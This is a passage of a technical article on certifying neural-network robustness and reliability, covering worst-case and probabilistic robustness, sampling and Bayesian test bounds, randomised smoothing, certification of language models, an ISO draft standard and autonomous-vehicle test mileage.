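probabilistic robustness at x:
    probability that output(x') differs from output(x) ≤ κ,
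    where x' is x plus a change drawn from a stated distribution
```

For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel. Both definitions treat the network's answer on the original input as correct, so a classifier that labels a dog in the snow as a bear, and keeps doing so whatever noise is added, counts as perfectly robust on that picture.

Suppose the toy classifier, which reports which of its two inputs is larger, receives sensor readings with errors of up to 0.1, and the true values are 1 and 0.81. If the first sensor reads 0.1 too low and the second 0.1 too high, the classifier receives (0.9, 0.91) and gives the wrong answer, so it is not worst-case robust. But if each error is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, independently of the other, the classifier gives the wrong answer for about one in 800 pairs of readings. It is probabilistically robust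 if the limit on wrong answers is 1%, but not if the limit is 0.1%.

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, put both definitions on one scale. They give every output a safety level, which is negative if the output is unsafe. In the toy example, the safety level could be the first reading minus the second. The worst-case robustness level is the lowest safety level that any permitted input produces, here −0.01. The probabilistic level is the highest value that the safety level reaches or exceeds with probability 1 − κ, which is about +0.018 for κ = 1%. The worst-case level never exceeds the probabilistic level, and the two are equal when κ is zero.

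### Proof, search and sampling

A worst-case claim needs a proof that covers every permitted input. A search can disprove the claim by finding one failing input, but an unsuccessful search does not prove it. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) note in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* that exact proof is NP-hard and did not yet extend to common image classifiers. The CLEVER score, which Dong and colleagues used, only estimates the smallest change that makes a network fail. According to Webb and colleagues, the estimate is often too high, because attacks have found smaller changes that cause failure.

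A probabilistic claim needs only random samples and a confidence bound on the failure probability. The tester draws changes from the stated distribution, runs the network on each altered input and counts the failures, without looking inside the network. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, prove that a certain number of runs without a failure is enough:

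```
number of runs ≥ (2/κ) × (ln(1/δ) + 1)
```

Here δ is the accepted chance that a lucky sample leads to a false certificate. For κ = 0.1% and δ = 1 in 100,000, the tester needs about 25,000 runs, regardless of the network's size.

They used this rule to find how much random noise a digit classifier tolerates. The table gives the largest change per pixel they could certify for three ReLU networks, averaged over ten images.

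| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | No failing change | At most 0.1% of changes fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 20 | 0.027 | 0.350 |
| 2 × 1,024 | 0.032 | 0.607 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 0.010 | 0.569 |

For the largest network, the probabilistic radius is 59 times the worst-case one. Noise at the probabilistic radius can change each pixel by more than half the full range, assuming the usual scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Part of the gap comes from the methods. The algorithm behind the worst-case figures underestimates the true radius, probably by more for larger networks, and each probabilistic certificate rules out only one randomly chosen wrong digit, not all nine. But much of the gap is real, and a simple calculation shows why.

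### An attacker does not choose at random

A simple classifier might multiply each of 784 pixels by +1 or −1, add the results and answer according to whether the total is positive. An attacker who may change every pixel by up to ε can make all the changes move the total in the same direction, shifting it by 784ε. Independent random changes of up to ε mostly cancel, and typically shift the total by about 16ε. If the total for some image is 100ε, random noise will change the answer less than once in a billion attempts, but the attacker can change it by altering each pixel by 0.13ε.

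Real networks are more complicated, but a ReLU network is linear while its pattern of active units stays fixed, so the same thing can happen near any image. The attacker finds the harmful direction from the gradient and may need to compute the gradient only once.

Random tests can easily miss a failure that such an attack finds. Suppose one permitted change in a million makes the network fail. If a tester draws 10,000 changes at random, the probability that the network passes on all of them is 0.99. An attacker who follows the gradient may find a failure on the first attempt.

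Webb and colleagues showed that random sampling can miss failures, using a network small enough for exact proof. The network predicts from six inputs whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had stated 500 properties that its answers should satisfy, and formal verification had shown that 172 of them can be violated. Ten billion random samples per property found no violation for eight of the 172. Their approach used multilevel splitting, a rare-event method that moves towards failures in stages, and found violations of all 172. But they accept that it may be unsuitable against an effective adversary, because failing inputs can be too rare for any sampling method to find. A single failing point can have a probability of exactly zero.

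### When each definition fits

Worst-case robustness seems to suit a component that somebody may attack, and probabilistic robustness one that meets only noise. Levy and Katz, whose work on image classifiers is described below, argue that widely used aerospace systems are more likely to encounter random disturbances than inputs crafted by an attacker. Aviation already treats engine failures probabilistically, by estimating how often they happen and designing the aircraft to cope.

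The worst-case definition can be useful even when nobody is attacking, because the tester may not know how the disturbances are distributed. A proof that no change within ε causes a failure holds for every distribution over those changes. However, such proofs usually cover only tiny changes. A certified radius of 0.01 per pixel is of little help with fog, which can change pixel values by much more than that.

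The strict definition also can't distinguish good networks from bad ones if none of them satisfies it. Webb and colleagues consider it almost certainly infeasible to train a perfectly robust network to recognise objects in front of a vehicle. A manufacturer using the strict definition would therefore learn only that every candidate has some failing input, while a violation probability would show which candidate fails least often.

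The acceptable failure rate per input also depends on how often the component runs. A limit that sounds strict for one input may be far too loose for a vehicle, even without an attacker. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes a million in about nine hours. If each picture has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, a single car will have a failure about every nine hours, and a fleet of 1,000 cars will have one about every 33 seconds.

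*PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of training methods, notes that training a network to resist attacks often improves its probabilistic robustness as well. But the benefit has limits. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier as it was trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Its probabilistic robustness to changes of up to 0.2 improved, but its robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to fall after about 20 passes through the training data.

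### Reading the failure rate from a curve

Estimating the probability of rare failures by sampling alone takes many samples. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) reduces the number needed by assuming that the results follow a bell curve. It makes about a thousand randomly altered copies of an image and records, for each copy, the network's highest confidence in any label other than its original answer. A copy counts as a failure if this confidence exceeds 60%. *RoMA* then fits a bell curve to the recorded values and estimates the probability of failure from the curve's tail.

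One test used 10,000 altered copies of an image, with each pixel changed by up to 0.04. The recorded confidence had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059, so the limit of 0.6 lay about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. This gives a failure probability of about 4%.

The results fit a bell curve for fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. For the others, Levy and Katz apply the Box-Cox transformation, which raises every value to a power chosen to make the results look more like a bell curve. If a statistical test still detects a departure from the curve, the method gives no answer. In the experiment that compared categories of image, it gave an answer for 90% of the images.

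In that experiment, the average failure probability was 2.9% for pictures of cats and 0.6% for pictures of trucks. A single average for the whole network would have hidden this nearly fivefold difference. Levy and Katz suggest that engineers could use separate averages to set a stricter limit for stop signs than for parking signs.

They also claim that the statistical test guarantees that the scores are sound, which is too strong. Passing the test means only that the sample shows no clear departure from a bell curve. A thousand samples contain almost no information about events that happen once in a million, and a small pocket of failing inputs would leave the fitted curve unchanged. The method is reasonable for failure probabilities of a few percent, but unreliable for the tiny ones that safety engineers need.

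In the example above, at least about half of the altered images must have received a different label from the original, because a label with more than half of the total confidence is always the predicted label. Under the 60% rule, RoMA counts only 4% of the altered images as failures. Levy and Katz justify ignoring the rest by arguing that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when confidence is low, but this argument works only if someone is there to respond.

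### Which changes does the tester draw?

A probabilistic result depends on the distribution of changes as much as on the network. The toy classifier shows how large the effect can be. The true values are again 1 and 0.81, and neither error ever exceeds 0.1:

| How the sensor errors arise | Probability of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Independently, anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1 | 1 in 800 |
| Independently, always either −0.1 or 0.1 | 1 in 4 |
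| Always the same error in both sensors | 0 |

A tester who knows only that the errors stay within 0.1 has no basis for choosing between these rows, so a tester who wants a good result can pick the third.

The independent errors in the first row are the usual choice for images because they are easy to generate. Levy and Katz mention scratches on a camera lens as a natural disturbance, but their experiments change each pixel slightly and at random. A scratch changes only a few neighbouring pixels, but by a large amount. It may fall outside the permitted range, and random pixel noise would almost never resemble it. To estimate how often scratches cause failures, a tester would need pictures taken through scratched lenses, or a realistic simulation of them.

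### How sampling can give a worst-case guarantee

Developers can get a worst-case guarantee from random samples if they change the classifier. Randomised smoothing makes many noisy copies of an input, runs the original network on each, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published a widely used guarantee for this method in 2019. The guarantee applies to the voting system, not to the original network.

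Suppose that the noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the network answers "pedestrian" on a share *p* of the noisy copies. An attacker who shifts the image also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies around it. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so "pedestrian" cannot lose many votes. The worst possibility is that all the other answers lie on the side towards which the attacker moves. Even then, "pedestrian" keeps its majority within this distance:

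```
certified distance = σ × z(p)
where a share p of a bell curve lies below z(p) standard deviations above its mean
```

With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 99%, z(*p*) is 2.33 and the distance is 0.58. With *p* = 50%, the distance is zero because the vote could already go either way. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. An attacker who spreads a change of 0.58 evenly over 784 pixels can alter each by about 0.02.

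The tester has to estimate *p* by sampling, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong. If the certificate is right, no attack within the distance can succeed. This partly reconciles the two definitions, but the system must run the network many times for every input, and noise strong enough to give a useful distance also makes the images harder to recognise.

Smoothing takes more computation for language models. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to the detection of harmful prompts, with certificates against attackers who change some of the tokens or add text at the end. It uses a million random samples for each of 50 prompts, and the full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight graphics processors. Each individual certificate holds with 99% confidence. If each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all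 50 were right would be about 60%. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues certify language models against synonym substitutions and criticize earlier methods based on deleting words for giving loose guarantees.

### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

A small neighbourhood around an input is less useful for text than for images. Two requests can mean the same thing but share almost no words, while adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang et al.) argues that methods based on such neighbourhoods do not naturally apply to attacks made through prompts. Recent work instead defines a probability distribution over whole prompts and bounds how often the model fails on prompts drawn from it.

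*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (2024) bounds the probability that a model's responses are unbiased when a random prefix is added to prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. The prefixes are drawn from one of three distributions, which consist of random tokens, mixtures of human-written jailbreaks, or jailbreaks altered in the model's internal representation of text. Each distribution gives a separate certificate, so a good result with random tokens would not show that the model withstands jailbreaks.

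Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, provide a programming language for describing such distributions. A program draws related items from a graph, such as weather conditions or questions on similar subjects, and turns them into prompts. It draws each prompt independently, as the statistics require. They expect some failures will always exist in such a large space of inputs, so they regard statistical certification as the strongest guarantee attainable in practice. One test showed with high confidence that Qwen-VL gives a safe answer at most 10% of the time for driving scenes with right turns in rainy weather.

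Conversations are harder to certify because the model has to stay safe at every turn. If each turn is guaranteed to be safe with a probability of only 99%, multiplying gives a guarantee of 82% for 20 turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to slow this decline by grouping the states of a conversation into modes. It bounds the chance of staying safe within a mode separately from the chance of moving safely to another. Wang et al. avoid the multiplication by treating a whole conversation as one sample. They link harmful questions with similar meanings in a graph and draw random paths through it. For the worst model they tested, the certified probability of a catastrophic response was at least 70% for some distributions.

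Language models also choose their answers at random, so even one prompt has a failure probability. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds this probability without sampling. The tool reads the model's probability for every possible next token and explores the most probable continuations first. Suppose the safe answers it has completed have a total probability of 0.55 and the harmful ones 0.15. The remaining 0.30 is unexplored, so the probability of a safe answer lies between 0.55 and 0.85. The tool classifies a prompt as risky if the upper bound is below 0.9, so this prompt is risky.

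They applied this to 300 prompts for each of three tasks, drawn at random from ordinary requests combined with hostile instructions. The five open models had 4 to 70 billion parameters. For every model, with 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy distribution had more than a 10% chance of making it reveal an email address from a leaked collection. The share of prompts likely to produce toxic text varied much more, from at least 14% for one model to at least 83% for three others.

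Wadhwa and colleagues also report that their tool certifies up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as sampling with the same budget. But the sampling method had to reach certainty too, by adding up the probabilities of the distinct answers it had seen. An ordinary confidence bound would probably have identified many of those prompts as risky, with a small chance of error.

Nearly all these results show that models are unsafe, which is easier than showing that they are safe. On the secure coding task, BEAVER classified 103 of the 300 prompts as risky for the smallest model and 54 as safe, and left 143 undecided, so the true share of risky prompts among the 300 could be anywhere from 34% to 82%. The answers were at most 32 tokens long, and the number of continuations to explore grows quickly with length. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues,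 2026) computes useful lower bounds on the probability of harmful output even when that probability is extremely small. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that a lower bound can prove that a prompt is dangerous but cannot prove that it is safe.

The hostile instructions in the BEAVER experiments came from a fixed collection, with 100 to 200 for each request. A newly invented instruction is outside that distribution, so the certificate does not cover it. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) aims for a stronger guarantee, an upper limit on the probability of an off-topic answer that holds even against an adversary. As with smoothing, the guarantee applies to a modified system, here the model with a guardrail around it.

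### A draft international standard

ISO (2025), the international standards body, describes statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks in a draft standard, ISO/IEC 24029-3. The draft complements an existing part of the series that covers formal methods. ISO registered the draft on 2 December 2025, and the vote among its national members closed on 28 April 2026. ISO's catalogue still lists the standard as under development, so the text may change.

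The draft first asks developers to define the domain in which the network should work. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions inside that domain, such as background noise for a German speech recogniser. It also covers small changes that an attacker designs. Out-of-distribution robustness concerns inputs from outside the domain, such as Austrian German for a recogniser designed for the German of Germany. It also covers a change in proportions, such as when 80% of the speakers are men but developers designed the recogniser for equal numbers of men and women.

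Developers may then specify what the network should do when its input changes. The draft names four properties:

| Property | What the tester checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The output stays the same | Swapping two letters does not change a text's classification |
| Sensitivity | The output changes only within a limit | Adding a positive phrase does not make a review's positive score fall noticeably |
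| Relevance | The parts of the input that influenced the output are acceptable | A bear classifier relies on the animal and not on the snow |
| Reachability | A sequence of outputs does not lead to a forbidden state | A steering network does not drive the car off the road |

Relevance depends on human judgement, and the draft warns that generalising from a few inputs amplifies the judge's bias. It also warns that, for reachability, sampling can miss dangerous sequences and the chance of missing them is hard to estimate.

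One way to measure robustness is the drop in performance between normal and altered data. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to their railway images, the network's score fell by 13.8 percentage points. Under the draft, they would have had to choose and justify a limit before running the test. The network would count as robust to fog with a limit of 15 points, but not with a limit of 10. The draft gives no numbers because the right limit depends on the use.

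Another measure is the probability that a random change violates the chosen property, for which the draft cites Webb and colleagues. The network counts as robust if this probability is below a threshold the developers set in advance. For attacks, the draft measures how often the network misclassifies inputs that an algorithm has altered within a fixed limit. The draft therefore uses both ideas of robustness, although its test against attacks only searches for counterexamples and does not prove that none exist.

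ISO acknowledges that these statistical approaches "are not sound", meaning that they can pass a network that violates the property. It also says they can explore the entire input space, which is true only in that a sample may come from anywhere in it. The draft sets neither a minimum number of samples nor a confidence level for passing, so a network can pass after too few tests. Suppose the limit is one failure in ten million and the true rate is one in a million. A tester who draws 10,000 random changes will see no failures 99% of the time, estimate the probability of failure as zero, and declare the network robust.

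## How many tests are needed to support a claimed failure rate?

ISO's draft standard sets no minimum number of tests, but the minimum can be calculated for a component that passes every test. Suppose the component's failure rate is *p*, and a tester draws *n* inputs independently from the distribution that the component will meet in use. The component passes one test with probability 1 − *p* and all of them with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A component with a failure rate of one in a thousand passes all of 3,000 tests only about 5% of the time, and one with a higher failure rate does so even less often.

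The 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have a probability of exactly 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The 95% describes the procedure rather than the component, meaning that a tester who follows the procedure will state a bound below the true failure rate in at most 5% of repetitions, whatever that rate is.

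If the component fails once or twice, the tester needs more tests to support the same claim:

| Claimed failure rate | Tests, no failures | Tests, one failure | Tests, two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion |

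The number of tests needed does not depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs. Supporting a limit of one failure in ten million requires 30 million tests without a failure, which is 3,000 times as many as 10,000 tests.

When no failures are permitted in 3,000 tests, a component that only just meets a claim of one failure in 1,000 has a 95% chance of being rejected, and one with a true rate of one in 10,000 still has a 26% chance. If the tester responds to a failure by continuing to 4,700 tests and using the next column, which permits one failure, a component with a true rate of one in 1,000 has two chances to pass. Its overall probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. To keep the 95% confidence level, the tester has to fix the number of tests and the permitted number of failures in advance.

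Running a network on three billion pictures is feasible, since it takes 35 days at 1,000 pictures a second. But somebody also has to collect the pictures and label each one correctly. At ten seconds a picture, the labelling alone would take one person about 4,200 years, working 2,000 hours a year.

### What a clean run predicts

Unlike a confidence bound, Bayesian testing gives the chance that a component will get through its next thousand uses, which is what its owner probably wants to know. The tester first states how probable each failure rate is, which is called a prior distribution, and then revises those probabilities using the test results. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for suppliers of the European Space Agency, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) use a uniform prior for a tester who knows nothing beforehand, which makes every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally probable.

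Under this prior, the probability of passing *n* tests in a row is 1/(*n* + 1), the average of (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> over all failure rates. The probability of passing *n* + *m* in a row is likewise 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the prediction:

```
after n clean tests:
probability of passing the next m tests = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)
probability of passing the next n tests = (n + 1) / (2n + 1), about one half
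```

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the chance of no failures in the next 3,000 inputs is about 50%, and the chance of none in the next 30,000 is 9%.

Strigini and Littlewood calculate that after 4,602 tests without a failure, there is a 99% probability that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. They warn against then treating the rate as one in 1,000 for all purposes, because there is still a 1% probability that it is higher, possibly much higher. The table shows predictions based on these tests, and how many tests would be needed to restore each prediction if one of them failed.

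| Future uses | Chance of at least one failure after 4,602 clean tests | Tests needed for the same prediction if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 1% | 9,229 |
| 500 | 10% | 9,450 |
| 1,000 | 18% | 9,681 |

A requirement stated as a confidence bound would need only 6,635 tests after one failure. Strigini and Littlewood recommend stating requirements for critical systems as predictions, partly because this is more cautious.

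### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider it reasonable for aviation to target less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a single system installed on every aircraft in a fleet of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft contains many critical systems.

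Some researchers argue that testing cannot show that software meets a failure rate as low as one failure per billion hours. If continuously running software has gone *t* hours without a failure, a tester with no other knowledge can give only even odds that it will survive another *t* hours. For even odds of surviving a billion hours, the tester must first observe a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years.

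NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how much parallel testing would help in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991). If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, one copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and a single failure gives little information about the rate.

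Both papers also examine whether developers could get around the problem by correcting each fault that testing reveals and extrapolating the improvement. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and correcting them improves the program less. In one data set that Littlewood and Strigini present, reaching an average of 289 seconds between failures took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching 1,054 seconds took 70 times that long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for six experimental programs to aviation's target. Even assuming that each program handled only one input a minute in use and that testing ran 1,000 times faster, they estimated that reaching the target would take 19 to 66 years of testing.

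Redundancy does not avoid the need for this testing, because its benefit depends on how often the programs fail together. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every output, and each fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two of them fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. At one run per second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours. If they tend to fail together, the rate could be as high as about one in 100 hours. To rule this out, a tester would have to show that joint failures are rarer than the target failure rate for the whole system, which takes the same impossible amount of testing. Experiments have found that programs written by different teams fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The reason for joint failures is even plainer for networks trained on the same pictures, since a gap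 in the pictures affects all of them.

A developer's good record adds only limited support for a claimed failure rate. If ten out of ten past projects met their targets and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is 11/12. The remaining chance of about 8% is far too large for a system that must almost never fail.

Later writers often credited the 1993 paper with setting a fixed limit on the failure rate that can be demonstrated, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject this reading. The rate a team can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. They also saw some use in statistical testing. Their 1997 guidelines put the probability of the timing fault that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch at more than one in 100 per mission, so about 300 realistic tests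 would have had at least a 95% chance of exposing it.

### Driving to safety

The same arithmetic applies to autonomous cars, whose safety people usually compare with human drivers'. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show with 95% confidence that they match or beat such rates. The last column assumes that the vehicles are 20% safer than human drivers and gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of showing that they are safer.

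| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no such event to show a rate no higher | Miles to show an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not test-drive their cars far enough before sale to establish their safety from the number of deaths. But this was partly because the fleets were small. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would cover the same distance in six weeks.

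Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026 (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*), and the company calculates that they had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. An independent study of about 50 million of Waymo's miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

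There is much less evidence on deaths. The figure of 275 million miles applies only if the fleet has had no deaths and the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same throughout. A single death raises it to about 435 million. The crash evidence also came from cars already carrying passengers, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could show beforehand. That evidence covers whole vehicles, so it does not give the failure rate of any one component.

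### Using what engineers already believe

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have checked a simple emergency-stop system thoroughly, or run a vehicle for billions of miles in simulation. Bayesian testing can include this knowledge in the prior, but the prior must assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence that detailed. If tests produce few or no failures, the details an engineer assumed without evidence can determine the result.

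Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial description of the prior. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask the assessor for an ambitious engineering goal ε and the confidence θ that the vehicle has already met it. They also ask for a lowest possible failure rate, since a tyre can burst however good the software is. Many priors fit these numbers, and a theorem identifies the one that gives the least confidence in the claimed failure rate *p* after the test.

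When there have been no failures, the worst prior has only two points. It puts the probability θ at exactly ε, the highest failure rate that still meets the goal. It puts the rest just above *p*, where a vehicle breaks the claim by so little that testing is least likely to expose it. The result is:

```
                         θ × (1 − ε)^n
confidence = ───────────────────────────────────
             θ × (1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ) × (1 − p)^n
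```

Suppose the claim is that the vehicle causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, and the goal is a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the vehicle meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence in the claim. An assessor who is only 10% confident before testing needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's method requires 275 million.

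The saving comes entirely from the assessor's confidence. An assessor who is already 95% confident that the vehicle meets the goal needs no test miles. The method keeps unsupported details out of the prior, but someone still has to justify the 90%. It is hard to justify a claim that a vehicle is 100 times safer than a human driver before it has driven anywhere. Once deaths occur, the method can become much stricter than the alternatives. In an example with 43 deaths, it required 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion under Kalra and Paddock's approach, because 43 deaths are very hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect vehicle.

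Zhao and colleagues extend the method to vehicles that change. Suppose version A has driven its 69 million clean miles and the developer replaces it with version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no less safe, A's miles count in full. If the assessor is 99% sure, B needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The same figures apply when an unchanged vehicle moves to a new city. If developers retrain a network every few weeks, even a small doubt about each new version therefore adds millions of miles of testing.

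Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects that all these calculations treat every mile as equivalent. A vehicle could collect most of its failure-free miles on quiet motorways and then operate in city traffic. Popov instead gives each operating condition its own failure rate and calculates the overall rate as their average, weighted by how often each condition occurs. The method also includes uncertainty about those frequencies.

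In this model, driving without a failure can raise the predicted failure rate. Suppose an assessor expects one failure per million miles by day and 100 by night, with 10% of the miles at night. The predicted overall rate is then 10.9 per million miles. The vehicle drives 1,000 miles without a failure, half of them at night. That drive is too short to change the assessor's estimate of either rate much, but it may convince the assessor that night driving is more common than expected. If the assessor raises the night share to 30%, the predicted overall rate rises to 30.7 per million miles.

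Popov describes his examples as contrived, so they show that the simpler methods can be too optimistic but not how large the error usually is. He also doubts that assessors can justify high prior confidence, citing evidence that object recognition for vehicles succeeds only about 80% of the time and that safety monitors are far from perfect.

### Adding up failures cell by cell

A reliability model from the University of Liverpool applies a similar weighting to a single classifier, but with much smaller divisions. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), the aim is to estimate the probability that the classifier mislabels a random input in use. The assessor divides the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimates the share of inputs in each cell that the classifier gets wrong, and weights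 each share by the operational profile:

```
failure rate = sum over all cells of
               (share of inputs in use that fall in the cell)
               × (share of inputs in the cell that the classifier gets wrong)
```

An example with four very large cells shows how the sum works:

| Cell | Share of use | Share wrong | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 80% | 0.01% | 0.008% |
| Foggy day | 10% | 0.1% | 0.010% |
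| Clear night | 8% | 0.2% | 0.016% |
| Foggy night | 2% | 5% | 0.100% |
| All | 100% | | 0.134% |

Foggy nights make up 2% of use but cause three quarters of the failures, so more data or a better sensor would help most in those conditions.

The real cells are small neighbourhoods of similar inputs, and the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong in each cell resembles the probabilistic robustness of Webb and colleagues. Unlike that measure, the Liverpool model compares the classifier's answers with the right label, so a classifier that calls a snowy dog a bear in every version of the picture counts as wrong throughout the cell. To avoid labelling every altered picture, the assessor assumes that pictures of different classes differ by some minimum distance, so that all the pictures in a small enough cell have the same right label.

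The main difficulty is the number of cells. Dividing each of 784 pixels into just two ranges gives 2<sup>784</sup> cells, or about 10<sup>236</sup>. An assessor can test only a sample of these, which reintroduces sampling error. The assessor also needs a probability for each cell, which requires a detailed model of which pictures the camera will take. Any error in that model directly affects the cells' weights.

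Dong and colleagues tried the approach on synthetic and benchmark datasets, a simulated underwater vehicle, a physical ground vehicle and a healthcare application. These case studies show that a team can derive a numerical claim about a system from a trained classifier. They do not check very low estimates, which would require the long period of operation that the model is supposed to replace. A more modest use of the approach is to supply evidence for the prior confidence that conservative Bayesian inference needs. Some researchers developed both methods and see them as complementary.

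### When 3,000 tests are worth fewer

The formula 3/*n* assumes that the oracle, the person or program that judges each output, detects every failure. Strigini and Littlewood correct for an imperfect oracle by dividing the bound by the share of failures that it detects. For example, 3,000 tests with no detected failures support a failure rate of one in 900 if the oracle detects 90% of failures, and one in 500 if it detects half.

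A tester can measure the share of failures that the oracle detects by planting known failures. By the same formula, an oracle that catches all of 300 planted failures misses at most 1% of such failures, with 95% confidence. But the correction works only if the real failures resemble the planted ones. If the person labelling night scenes overlooks the same darkly dressed pedestrians as the network does, the oracle detects none of those failures, and running more tests will not reveal them.

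Wrong labels can also make correct outputs look like failures. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect network would appear to fail about three times in 3,000 tests. Testers can recheck every apparent failure, since there are few of them, but to find failures that nobody noticed they would have to recheck all the passes. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that fast, cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so there is now more doubt about the test equipment and the oracle than about the number of tests.

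Using the same tests repeatedly weakens the evidence in another way. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a detector, runs each on the same 3,000 pictures and keeps one that passes them all. If every version has a true failure rate of one in 1,000, each has a 5% chance of passing. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 64%. The versions will often fail on the same pictures, which lowers this chance by an unknown amount. Dividing the permitted 5% by 20 is a safe correction, and it raises the number of tests from 3,000 to about 6,000.

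This correction takes little effort, but it does not help if the developer uses the results to retrain the network. A developer who adds the pictures the network got wrong to the training data and repeats the test will eventually get a run with no failures, which may show only that the network has learned those pictures. Strigini and Littlewood report that assessors in some safety-critical fields, such as nuclear power, treat any changed program as a new one and evaluate it from the beginning. The case for this is stronger with a network, because retraining can change every weight.

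The tests must also be independent. Strigini and Littlewood explain why successive tests of control software often are not. The inputs follow a path, such as the approach to a runway, and once the path enters a region where the software fails, the next input is likely to fail too. Successive video frames are dependent in the same way. If a tester takes 3,000 frames from 30 clips, and the detector either handles a whole clip or fails throughout it, the tester has run only 30 independent tests, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

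Most cases lie between these extremes. Survey statisticians use a rule of thumb for groups of equal size:

```
effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)
m = tests per group
r = correlation between two tests in the same group
```

With 100 frames per clip and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 275 independent tests, enough to support a claimed failure rate of about one in 90. Adding clips would increase the number of independent tests much faster than adding frames from the same clips. When tests must run in sequence, Strigini and Littlewood recommend sampling moments that are far apart, or counting a burst of failures as a single event.

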